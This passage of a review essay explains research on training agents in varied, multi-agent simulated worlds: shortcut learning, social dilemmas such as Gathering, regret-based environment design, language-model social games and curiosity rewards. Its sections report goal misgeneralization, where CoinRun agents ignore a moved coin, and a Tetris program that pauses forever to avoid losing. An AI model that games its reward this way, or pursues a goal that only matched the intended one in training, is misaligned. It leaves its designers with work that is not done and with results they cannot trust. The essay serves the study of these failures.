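# Training AI in simulated, embodied and multi-agent environments to produce cooperation and causal reasoning

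## The proposal and the terms it needs

Most AI systems learn from a fixed collection of examples, or by practicing a task alone. One line of machine learning research instead places learning systems in simulated worlds, often with a body to control and other learning systems to interact with, where they learn by trial and error. Some proponents expect this to produce more than skill at games. They argue that if the worlds vary enough, other learners share them, and exploration earns some reward of its own, then cooperating and understanding cause and effect should work better than any narrow trick, and training should favor them. The start-up Softmax has made a version of this idea its research program. Proponents want to avoid systems that learn brittle rules from static, single-player tasks and do well only until something changes.

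*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) argues against training agents alone, starting with an example from Go. A lone player who wants to enclose as much of the board as possible need only line the edge with stones, and after discovering this has nothing left to learn. With an opponent, the same board and stones make a game that people have studied for millennia. An agent that learns alone can become only as clever as its environments require, so human designers have to keep inventing new ones, a bottleneck that Leibo and colleagues call the "problem problem". Other learners may supply new problems without this design work, because each change in one agent's strategy changes the best reply for the rest, a process they call an autocurriculum.

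*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case in terms of data. A system trained on a static dataset can learn only the relationships in it. A system that acts in a world generates its own data, but if that world is small and unchanging, it soon repeats the same actions in the same situations, and the data stop being new. Rewards for novelty can keep it exploring, though a designer must still decide in which direction. Other agents provide a source of new data because they keep changing the world that each of them faces.

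Both groups treat the proposal as a conjecture. Leibo and colleagues point out that agents can cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, without ever building on what they learned. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues concede that existing multi-agent algorithms still fail to produce innovations that build on one another, and that methods for cooperative learning tend to generalize poorly to new situations. The proposal has recently spread from game-playing agents to language models. *Social World Model for Lifelong Social Intelligence* (2026) argues for treating the social consequences of a model's actions as a training signal in their own right.

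### Agents, policies and returns

An agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions in it. For example, an agent might start in the middle of a corridor of seven squares, with an apple at the right-hand end. At each step it moves left or right, and it receives a reward of 1 if it reaches the apple and 0 otherwise. An episode is one run, which ends when the agent reaches the apple or has taken twenty steps. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to pick an action from what it has observed.

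The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the apple and collects its reward on the third step gets a return of 0.9² = 0.81. An agent that wanders and arrives on the ninth step gets 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

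Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes actions followed by higher reward more likely. A common form, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return to expect after action a in situation s, and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and what the agent has just found, which is the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation s′. The step size α sets how much of that gap the update closes. Suppose α is 0.5 and all estimates start at zero. The first time the agent reaches the apple, the estimate for "move right" in the neighboring square rises to 0.5. In the next episode, the estimate for "move right" one square further back rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. After enough episodes, "move right" has the highest estimate in every square.

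None of this begins until the agent has found the apple once, so training mixes in random moves. These are enough in a corridor of seven squares. In a large world, where the useful behavior is a long and unlikely sequence of moves, random moves may never produce it, which is why researchers add rewards for exploration.

### Shortcuts

The corridor agent may have learned to go to the apple or just to go right. Both policies get a return of 0.81 in every training episode, so no amount of further training in that corridor will distinguish them. If the apple is moved to the left-hand end, "go to the apple" still gets 0.81, but "go right" gets nothing. The regret of "go right", which is the best achievable return minus the return it obtains, is then 0.81.

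"Go right" is a shortcut, a rule that earns reward in training but fails when an incidental feature of the training environments changes. The term in this sense goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which gave one name to failures that psychologists and statisticians already knew by several. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but no better than chance once the positions changed, because it had learned where the objects were and ignored their shape. The paper also cites a system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays that had partly learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from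 a metal token visible on the scan, and to rely on how common pneumonia was there.

They conclude that testing on data that resemble the training data cannot expose a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too, and that a larger dataset rarely removes it, because the misleading regularity usually persists at scale. Deliberate variation does help, at least in robotics, where randomizing colors, textures and lighting in a simulator considerably narrows the gap between simulated and real performance. This is some of the better evidence for the "vary the worlds" part of the proposal.

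However, varying the training worlds does not remove every shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues give another example of a shortcut, a program that learned to pause Tetris so that it never lost, instead of learning to play. Pausing would work just as well with other colors or pieces. The fault lies in what the designers rewarded, so more varied worlds with the same reward would not correct it. Agents can also fail through goal misgeneralization, in which they remain skilled in a new environment but pursue a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training.

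### The prisoner's dilemma

When several agents learn together, the best choice for each can leave all of them worse off, a problem that an agent acting alone does not face. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the player whose choices label the rows.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
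| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting scores 5 and cooperating scores 3. If the other player defects, defecting scores 1 and cooperating scores 0. Defecting is better either way, so two players who each follow their own interest score 1 each when they could have scored 3. Defecting is still better when a player is unsure what the other will do. If the other cooperates with probability p, defecting scores 1 + 4p on average and cooperating scores 3p, so the gain from a single defection is 1 + p, which grows as the other player becomes more likely to cooperate.

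A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by defecting, but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) use a somewhat wider formal test in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting while the other cooperates, and S for cooperating while the other defects. The test requires R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and at least one motive to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The payoffs above satisfy all five inequalities, so both motives are present.

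An algorithm that raises each agent's own reward will therefore tend to find mutual defection in the one-round game, which is the correct result for that objective. Adding other learners does not by itself make cooperation more rewarding, but repeated play can, because a player can respond to defection by defecting in a later round.

### Gathering

Real dilemmas rarely come down to one choice between two options. Whether a fishing fleet cooperates, for example, depends on what it does all season. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues therefore argued that cooperation is a property of policies, not of single actions. They called these extended dilemmas sequential social dilemmas and built a game, Gathering, to study one.

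Two agents move about a grid and collect apples for a reward of 1 each. An apple grows back after a set number of frames. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and a player hit twice leaves the game for a while. Tagging a rival earns no reward, and its only benefit is having the apples to oneself until the rival returns. The agents trained by Q-learning with small neural networks for 40 million steps, in episodes of 1,000 steps. Neither agent modeled the other's learning, and each treated the other as part of a slowly changing environment.

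The researchers varied how fast apples grew back and how long a tagged player stayed out, and trained agents separately under each combination. Agents learned to fire often where apples were scarce or where a tag removed a rival for a long time, and mostly left each other alone where apples were plentiful. These differences appeared early, and further training, when it changed the firing rate, nearly always raised it.

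To check whether this was strictly a social dilemma, the researchers treated policies from the plentiful worlds as cooperators and policies from the scarce ones as defectors, played them against each other, and entered the average rewards in a two-by-two table. Most of the tables that qualified as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed was one reason to defect, because an agent could remove a rival and take every apple. Fear was another, because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, while two aggressive agents take turns tagging each other and each gets some.

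*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), DeepMind's summary for general readers, reports that agents with larger networks fired more, however scarce the apples were. But larger networks led to more cooperation in a second game, Wolfpack, in which two wolves hunt a prey and earn more if both are near it when it is captured. Its explanation is that aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone, so extra capacity favored the more complex behavior in each game. These results count against expecting more capable learners to be more cooperative in general.

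Peaceful behavior in the worlds with plentiful apples is also weaker evidence of cooperation than it seems. When apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, an agent gains nothing by removing its rival, so one that leaves the other alone is not necessarily showing restraint. Sequential social dilemmas are still a standard test bed, though, and *SocialJax* (2025) is an evaluation suite built around them.

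### What Cooperative AI asked for

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) turned such concerns into a research agenda. They wanted training environments where agents need cooperative skills to succeed and researchers can measure those skills. Much of the field had worked on other problems, and its best-known results came from two-player games such as chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss and the players have no reason to cooperate. By a rough keyword count, work on purely conflicting interests drew around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and RL papers, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

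They grouped the missing skills under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and used small games to show why each matters. An agent willing to cooperate may defect because it does not understand what its partner wants. When a game has two stable outcomes and both players prefer the same one, understanding the payoffs is not enough, but a brief message can settle which outcome to aim for. Communication is less effective when interests conflict, and commitment may then help. If one player in the prisoner's dilemma can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. Institutions are the rules around the game, including conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, which sustain themselves once established, and norms, which others uphold through informal sanctions that mark or penalize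 a breach.

In their agenda, Dafoe and colleagues take each agent's basic preferences as given and leave the problem of making those preferences match human intentions largely to alignment research. They also warn that agents skilled at cooperating can use that skill to exclude or coerce outsiders.

### Three claims and the evidence each needs

The proposal combines claims about cooperation, norms and causal reasoning, and one could be true while the others are false. High reward in training does not establish any of them. The corridor agent, for example, earned the maximum reward with either policy. Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a system with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result, so each claim needs a test that the likely shortcut would fail.

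A test of cooperation should change the agent's partners, because two agents that learned side by side may have settled on habits that work only between them. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) sets out a protocol in which agents may train as much as they like in the test's physical world (its map, objects and rules) but must then deal with an unfamiliar background population without further learning. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps the rule that the tested agents have met none of the background individuals in training. A good test also includes partners that defect, since an agent that cooperates with everyone can be exploited, earning 0 each time it meets a defector in the prisoner's dilemma.

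A norm is a shared classification of behavior as permitted or not, upheld by the responses of others. If every population in training penalizes agents that pick red apples, an agent that avoids them may have learned to attend to what others penalize, or only that picking red apples brings a penalty. Moving the agent to a population that permits red apples and penalizes green ones would show which it had learned, provided it has never met that norm before and has some chance to observe the penalties.

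Training causal reasoning requires worlds with unfamiliar causal structures. Suppose a lamp in a simulated room lights whenever a door opens. The lamp may control the door, the door may control the lamp, or a hidden timer may control both. An agent may never learn which by watching alone, but it can find out by intervening, which means changing one thing itself and seeing whether the other changes. Turning on the lamp is written do(lamp = on) to distinguish it from observing that the lamp is lit. An agent that has memorized the wiring of its training rooms will fail in a room with different wiring, but one that has learned how to work out what controls what will not.

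A theoretical result gives reason to take success on such tests seriously. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent which keeps its regret low across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, a description of which variables influence which. The approximation improves as regret falls and becomes exact for an optimal agent. But the proof covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect the environment, such as predicting a label from an image, so it does not apply to an agent that switches lamps on and off to see what happens.

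## Choosing and ordering training environments

Varying the training worlds removes a shortcut only if the feature the shortcut relies on also varies. CoinRun, a simple platform game, shows how easily designers can miss that feature. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents handle levels they have never played. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin at the far right. A program can generate as many levels as a researcher wants, and they differ widely in layout and difficulty, but the coin is always at the end.

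In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and no other reward, and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers called this goal misgeneralization, to distinguish it from the more familiar failure in which an agent does nothing sensible in a new environment. They thought it could be more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to cause very bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

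They also trained agents with the coin moved in some levels. Moving it in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it more often reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere.

Other games needed more variation. In one maze, a mouse had to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner. Agents did better as the region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. In another maze, the target during training was a yellow line, and in the test the agents had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose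 the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had indicated whether color or shape mattered, so the designer would have had to notice the ambiguity and add levels to resolve it.

### Random levels and adversarial levels

The usual way to add variation is domain randomization. The designer lists the features of the environment that may change, such as wall positions, and the program picks new values for them at random in each episode. The agent trains to do well on average across the resulting environments. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) point out in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* that blocks scattered at random almost never form a maze, so an agent trained this way gets little practice navigating one. The distribution of environments also stays the same as the agent improves.

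An alternative is to train an adversary, a second network that builds levels in which the agent scores badly. The adversary can do this most reliably by walling off the goal, but an agent learns nothing from an impossible level. Dennis and colleagues wanted levels that were hard but solvable and suited to the agent's current abilities. They called the task of producing such levels unsupervised environment design, and they had the adversary maximize the agent's regret instead of minimizing its return.

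Regret is the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own. It is zero on an impossible level, where even the best policy gets nothing, and on a level the agent has mastered. It is high only where the agent does badly and another policy would do well.

The difficulty is that computing regret requires the best achievable return, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues estimated it with a second player. Their algorithm, PAIRED, trains three networks together: an adversary that builds levels, a protagonist (the agent they want to train) and an antagonist that plays the same levels. Each round of training has four steps:

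1. The adversary builds a level, placing the agent's start, then the goal, then the obstacles one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the level several times.
3. The program subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return and takes the difference as its estimate of regret.
4. The adversary and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. All three then update their policies by reinforcement learning.

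The adversary builds the levels, and its reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. If it walls off the goal, both players score zero and it gets no reward, so it does best with levels that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. When quick solutions score higher than slow ones, the easiest of these levels give it the most reward. Suppose the protagonist fails in two mazes, and the antagonist scores 0.9 in the short one and 0.6 in the long one. The short maze gives the larger difference, so the adversary has an incentive to build it first and to move on once the protagonist can solve it. This produces a curriculum without anyone having to design it by hand.

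Dennis and colleagues proved that if training reaches an equilibrium, the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy, meaning that its largest regret on any level is as small as possible. At an equilibrium, the protagonist cannot do better by changing its policy, and the adversary and antagonist cannot do better by changing theirs together. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training several networks against each other may never reach an equilibrium.

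In tests on hand-built mazes, PAIRED agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and another called Maze in 18%. Agents trained against an adversary that only minimized their return solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained with domain randomization solved neither.

The regret estimate also depends on the antagonist playing well. If both agents in CoinRun learned to run to the end of the level, they would miss a coin placed in the middle, and the estimated regret would be zero for the levels the protagonist most needed to train on.

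### Replaying and editing levels

Training a network to build levels is difficult because it gets feedback on a level only after placing dozens of pieces. Prioritized level replay (PLR) avoids this by generating levels at random and, as *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes it, keeping a buffer of those on which the agent seems to have the most to learn. Each episode uses either a level from the buffer or a new random one, which enters the buffer if its score for learning potential is high enough. A later version, robust PLR, uses new random levels only for scoring and trains the agent only on replayed ones. This discards some experience but gives PLR an equilibrium guarantee like PAIRED's.

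*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduces ACCEL, which adds editing. After the agent has trained on a replayed level, ACCEL makes small random changes to the level, such as adding or removing a wall, and keeps the new version if its estimated regret is high. Over many rounds of editing, simple levels can grow into complicated ones. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) explains the underlying assumption that a small edit changes regret only a little, so a level close to a useful one is probably useful too.

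These methods usually did better than PAIRED, whose adversary tended to build levels that were too similar. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) made PAIRED perform comparably, partly by rewarding the networks for varying their choices.

PLR and ACCEL have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from the agent's own results. One common estimate, MaxMC, is the highest return the agent has ever obtained on the level minus the return its value network currently predicts. Another, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which outcomes exceeded the network's predictions. Both take little compute, but neither uses the best return achievable on the level.

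### Average return and worst-case regret

A numerical example helps explain the case for regret as a remedy for goal misgeneralization. Suppose the coin is at the end of 98% of training levels and somewhere else in the other 2%. The agent earns 1 for reaching the coin and 0 for missing it, with no discounting.

| Policy | Average return | Regret when the coin is at the end | Regret when it is elsewhere |
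|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the end | 0.98 | 0 | 1 |

The "go to the end" policy has an average return only 0.02 below perfect, and because training never reaches an exact optimum, it could easily stop there. But the policy's maximum regret is 1, the worst possible score. An adversary that maximizes regret would give the agent only levels with the coin somewhere other than the end, where this policy earns nothing. The opposite shortcut, never checking the end, would also fail because the adversary would return to the ordinary levels, where the coin is at the end.

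Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalized this reasoning in two theorems in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal scores badly there on the right one. Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and suppose training finds some policy within ε of the best possible score, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They first prove that if α is no larger than ε, a policy that fully pursues the wrong goal can count as a success in training and still do badly in deployment. In the example α is 0.02, so this can happen whenever ε is 0.02 or more.

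Their second theorem is that a policy within ε of the minimax regret optimum is within ε of the best return on every mixture of levels, including one where every coin has moved. If the agent can see which level it is in, a single policy can be optimal on every level, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on every mixture of levels.

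The first theorem concerns only what average return permits, and training does not always settle on the wrong goal when it could. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to prevent most of the failure. The second theorem depends on two strong conditions, that the training program can produce the distinguishing levels and that the reward in them is correct. Maximizing regret will not help if the simulator cannot move the coin or if it rewards the agent for reaching the end of the level.

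Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze games. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner. In another, it usually lay on a dish, which the agent could mistake for the target. In the third, the agent collected keys and earned a reward for each chest it opened. Keys were scarce in training, so the agent could learn to value them for their own sake. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the agents only on distinguishing levels.

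With domain randomization, agents pursued the wrong goal in the corner game and the key game until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent this. The failing agents did well on ordinary levels and still reached the corner or collected the keys, so they had not simply failed to learn. PLR and ACCEL usually identified the rare distinguishing levels and replayed them far more often than they occurred at random. In the corner game, every version of both methods produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some versions did so at lower shares.

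How well this worked depended on the regret estimate. When the researchers supplied the true best return, computed by solving each maze, ACCEL was robust in all three games at every nonzero share they tried. With a practical estimate based on the agent's best past return, it did worse than plain domain randomization in the key game. The agent was unlikely to get a high return by chance in that game's distinguishing levels, which had few chests, so ACCEL underestimated the best possible return in them and chose other levels to replay.

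The choice of edits also mattered. In the main experiments, edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so ACCEL could only spread distinguishing levels that had already appeared by chance. When edits could create distinguishing levels, ACCEL could prevent the failure even if the original distribution contained none. The designer had to make these levels reachable through edits, but did not have to know in advance which levels would expose the wrong goal.

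### Whether the estimates measure regret

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) had already found problems with these estimates in *No Regrets*, using JaxNav, a simulator of wheeled robots that navigate by laser range readings. They took an agent trained with PLR, gathered 2,500 levels spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved, and compared each level's score with the agent's success rate. MaxMC rose slightly with success rate, when a measure of regret should fall. Positive value loss varied so much that levels the agent had already mastered often received high scores. The agent therefore spent much of its training on levels it could already solve. They suspected that the cause was the value network, which cannot predict a robot's return well when the robot sees little of its surroundings.

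They proposed scoring levels by learnability instead, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the level. Learnability is highest for levels that the agent solves half the time. The formula can be read as the chance of a successful attempt to learn from, p, multiplied by the room left for improvement, 1 − p. Their method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), periodically tests the agent on several thousand random levels, keeps those with the highest learnability, and trains the agent on a mixture of these and new random levels.

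Each agent was tested on 10,000 randomly generated solvable levels and scored on the ones where it did worst. On this measure, SFL beat PLR, ACCEL and domain randomization in both JaxNav and a standard set of mazes. Most methods did about equally well on the usual hand-built maze tests. With four robots sharing a map, the regret-based methods failed to beat even domain randomization.

However, Rutherford and colleagues found that training on a score close to true regret worked as well as SFL in JaxNav. They used only solvable levels and scored each by the agent's failure rate, which is close to true regret when every level can be solved. When they included unsolvable levels, the same score did poorly because it favored them.

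Learnability also has a weakness that is directly relevant to goal misgeneralization. The table below compares the scores for a solvable level where success earns 1 and failure earns 0. The last column is a simple version of the practical regret estimates, calculated as the agent's best return so far minus its average return.

| The agent solves the level | Learnability | True regret | Best return so far minus average |
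|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One time in ten | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Never | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row describes an agent that always runs past a coin in the middle of a level. The level's learnability is zero, just as it would be if the agent had mastered it, even though the agent's true regret is as high as possible. The practical estimate of regret is also zero, but a single lucky success would raise it almost to 1, while learnability would stay low until the agent succeeded more often. Even a low learnability score would be enough to select the level if the agent had mastered everything else, but if many other levels were still half-solved, those would come first. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the same objection in general terms, that learnability gives no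 weight to hard settings that are feasible but not yet solved. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

Some later work has adopted learnability, including *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026). Other researchers have tried to fix the regret estimates. In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) added a learned model's error in predicting what happens next in a level, on the grounds that an agent can misjudge a level because it misunderstands how the level works. They also prioritized levels that seemed to help the agent on other levels. In mazes, their agents did better after 10,000 updates than ACCEL's did after 20,000, in about half the training time.

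*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) shares three authors with *No Regrets*. It estimates regret from cases where the agent's return is lower than its value network predicted during the episode. If the network at some point predicts a return of 0.8 and the agent ends up with nothing, a better policy could perhaps have obtained the 0.8, so the drop counts toward regret. An overconfident network would also give high scores to impossible levels, so the researchers set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This again excludes levels in the bottom row of the table.

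They tested the new estimate in mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random layouts the agent can walk around the door and ignore the key, but in a few the door blocks the only route. A small change in layout can therefore make a level much harder, contrary to the assumption behind ACCEL's edits. PLR did very poorly with either of the older estimates and much better with the new one. SFL also did poorly, possibly because it measures only whether the agent succeeded in the end.

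In larger mazes, random generation rarely produced levels that needed the key. Mead and colleagues did better than PLR and ACCEL, even when those used the better estimate, with a network that builds each part of the maze as the agent sees it and so learns sooner which parts caused trouble. Their method took about four times as long to train as PLR or ACCEL. Their tests measured how often agents reached the goal, so it is still unknown whether the new estimate also reduces goal misgeneralization.

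*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) showed that even when regret is measured perfectly, learning can stall if some of it is impossible to remove. Suppose a level has two identical doors with a reward behind one of them. The agent can only guess, so its average regret is 0.5 however long it trains. Once its regret is below 0.5 on every other level, an adversary that maximizes regret will keep choosing this level, even though the agent could still improve on others. The paper proposed an algorithm that continues training on the remaining levels while preserving the worst-case guarantee.

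### Social games for language models

The methods so far use the agent's results to order its training. People can also set the order by hand, from easy tasks to hard ones. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) tried this with language models and social dilemmas. Groups of four models (Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek) played a two-player prisoner's dilemma for three rounds, then a four-player version, then a public goods game. The final test was ten rounds of the public goods game with punishment.

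In the public goods game, each of four players receives 20 tokens a round and chooses how many to put in a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the players, so a contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to the player who gave it and 1.2 in total to the other three. Each player gains by keeping its tokens, but the group earns the most if everyone contributes. In the version with punishment, a player can then spend a token to take three tokens from another player.

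After each game, another model, Claude Opus 4.1, read the record and wrote a short strategic lesson, which was added to the players' prompts for the next game. No network weights were trained. The table shows the average payoff in the final game. Each of the first four rows averages about 30 trials.

| Before the final game | Average payoff in tokens |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 211.7 |
| Short public goods game, with a lesson | 199.0 |
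| All the earlier games in random order, with lessons | 182.0 |
| All the earlier games in the planned order, with lessons | 153.6 |
| The planned order, with neutral lessons | 251.1 |

The full curriculum lowered payoffs by 27%, which Madmoun and Lahlou traced to the lessons. The lessons contained advice to defect early, which is reasonable in a prisoner's dilemma with only three rounds, but players also followed it in a ten-round game where cooperation had a better chance of succeeding. One player argued for defecting from the first round because of what had happened in the four-player dilemma. The researchers called this "learned pessimism" and found it in 62% of the reasoning they classified from the full curriculum. When they replaced the lessons with neutral remarks, such as advice to consider the options carefully, learned pessimism fell below 5% and payoffs rose to 251.1.

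But pessimism cannot be the whole explanation. Without punishment, the average payoff in a round is 20 + 0.6c, where c is the average contribution, so a group that contributed nothing would still average 200 tokens over ten rounds. An average of 153.6 means that punishment cost players at least 46 tokens each on average. Misusing the punishment option would cause such a loss, and Madmoun and Lahlou did find players who punished the lowest contributor by rote, even when the difference in contributions was small.

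The paper reports a cooperation rate of 0% under both the strategic and the neutral lessons. But by the same formula, a payoff of 251.1 requires players to have contributed at least 8.5 tokens a round on average, so the rate must count something narrower than contributing. The payoffs are a better guide to what the players did, but they are not very stable either. The same game with no curriculum and no messages gave 211.7 tokens in one set of runs and 184.4 in another, a difference almost half as large as the reported effect of the curriculum.

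Madmoun and Lahlou contrast the curriculum with a much simpler measure, letting each player send one word before acting. They tested this in a four-player stag hunt. Each player earns 10 if all four hunt the stag, but if anyone hunts a hare instead, those who hunted the stag earn nothing. Hunting a hare always earns 3. Groups of four different models chose the stag 0% of the time without messages and 96.7% of the time with them, mostly coordinating by sending the word "stag". In groups of two pairs of related models, messages raised the rate from 52.2% to 100%.

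The stag hunt behind this result is not a social dilemma, because a player who expects the others to hunt the stag earns most by joining them and so has no reason to break its word. In the public goods game, a player does have a reason to break its word. There, one-word messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% while average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5. Players who announced that they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. Messages did bring full contributions when the researchers raised the multiplier to 4, but each contributed token then returns a whole token to the player who gave it, so the player loses nothing by contributing. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview, also went from 0% to 100% cooperation with messages in this easier version.

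The experiment shows that bad advice in a prompt can make language models worse at a social game. It is weaker evidence about the order of training, because the models' weights never changed and mainly the written lesson carried over from one game to the next. The sequence also began with games in which defecting made sense. Madmoun and Lahlou did not test lessons written by people or a curriculum that starts with coordination games such as the stag hunt. They name that curriculum as a next step, along with fine-tuning, which would change the weights and so test whether playing the games teaches cooperation.

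## Curiosity rewards

An agent learns nothing from even a well-chosen level if it never reaches the reward. In Q-learning, estimates that start at zero stay there until the agent first receives a reward, so it can play for a million steps without learning. Rewards this rare are called sparse. If an agent picks randomly among four actions, its chance of producing one particular sequence of 20 is 1 in 4²⁰, or about one in a trillion.

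In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in a simulated maze of nine rooms, where the task gave a reward only for reaching the last room. Agents trained on that reward alone did not reach the last room in any trial. When the researchers added a curiosity reward, the agents typically learned to reach it every time.

The second reward is an intrinsic reward, which the training program computes from the agent's own learning or behavior and adds to the reward for the task:

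total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The weight β determines how much exploring counts. If it is too small, the agent behaves as if there were no bonus, and if it is too large, the agent may explore instead of doing the task. In early tests on five Atari games with sparse rewards, Burda and colleagues used an untuned weight of 0.01, and scores improved in four.

### Rewarding prediction error

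The simplest intrinsic reward is a bonus that shrinks each time the agent revisits a situation. A bonus of 1/√n on the nth visit, for example, is 1 the first time, 0.5 the fourth and 0.1 the hundredth. Counting visits works in a corridor of seven squares, but in a game that the agent sees as images, almost no image appears twice. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) therefore estimated the counts with a model of how common similar images had been.

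Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, rewarded the agent for reaching what it could not yet predict. Each step of training works as follows:

1. The agent takes action a in situation s and reaches situation s′.
2. An encoder turns the images of s and s′ into lists of numbers, φ(s) and φ(s′). A second network tries to work out from these lists which action the agent took, and training adjusts the encoder to make this easier.
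3. A forward model predicts φ(s′) from φ(s) and a. The prediction is φ̂(s′).
4. The intrinsic reward is (η/2)‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖², the squared prediction error multiplied by a scaling factor.

The forward model also trains on what happened, so the reward for familiar events falls. The encoder is meant to filter out distractions. If the forward model had to predict raw pixels, an agent watching leaves in a breeze would keep receiving a high reward, because the position of each leaf is unpredictable. The leaves don't help identify the agent's own action, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent them.

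With this reward alone, an agent crossed much of the first level of Super Mario Bros. and then explored later levels faster than an agent starting from scratch. In a larger study, Burda, Pathak and colleagues removed both the task reward and the end-of-episode signal from 54 environments. The curious agents still earned more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, for example, the agent sees less familiar patterns as it hits more bricks, and if it loses all its lives, it returns to a wall of bricks it has seen many times.

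The researchers suggested that game designers tend to put new things along the path to success, so an agent that seeks novelty often plays well. This may not be true of other environments, and even in Atari some curious agents did worse than random play. The learned skills also depended partly on how a level looked. Agents trained on the first Mario level did well on a second level with the same daytime colors. Earlier training helped less on a level with night colors, and it did not help there at all when the method used a fixed random encoder instead of a trained one.

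### Random networks and the Atari results

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) proposed a simpler measure of novelty, known as RND. It uses two networks. The first, the target, has random weights that never change, and turns an image x into an arbitrary list of numbers f(x). The second, the predictor, trains on the images the agent has seen and tries to produce the same list. The bonus is the remaining error:

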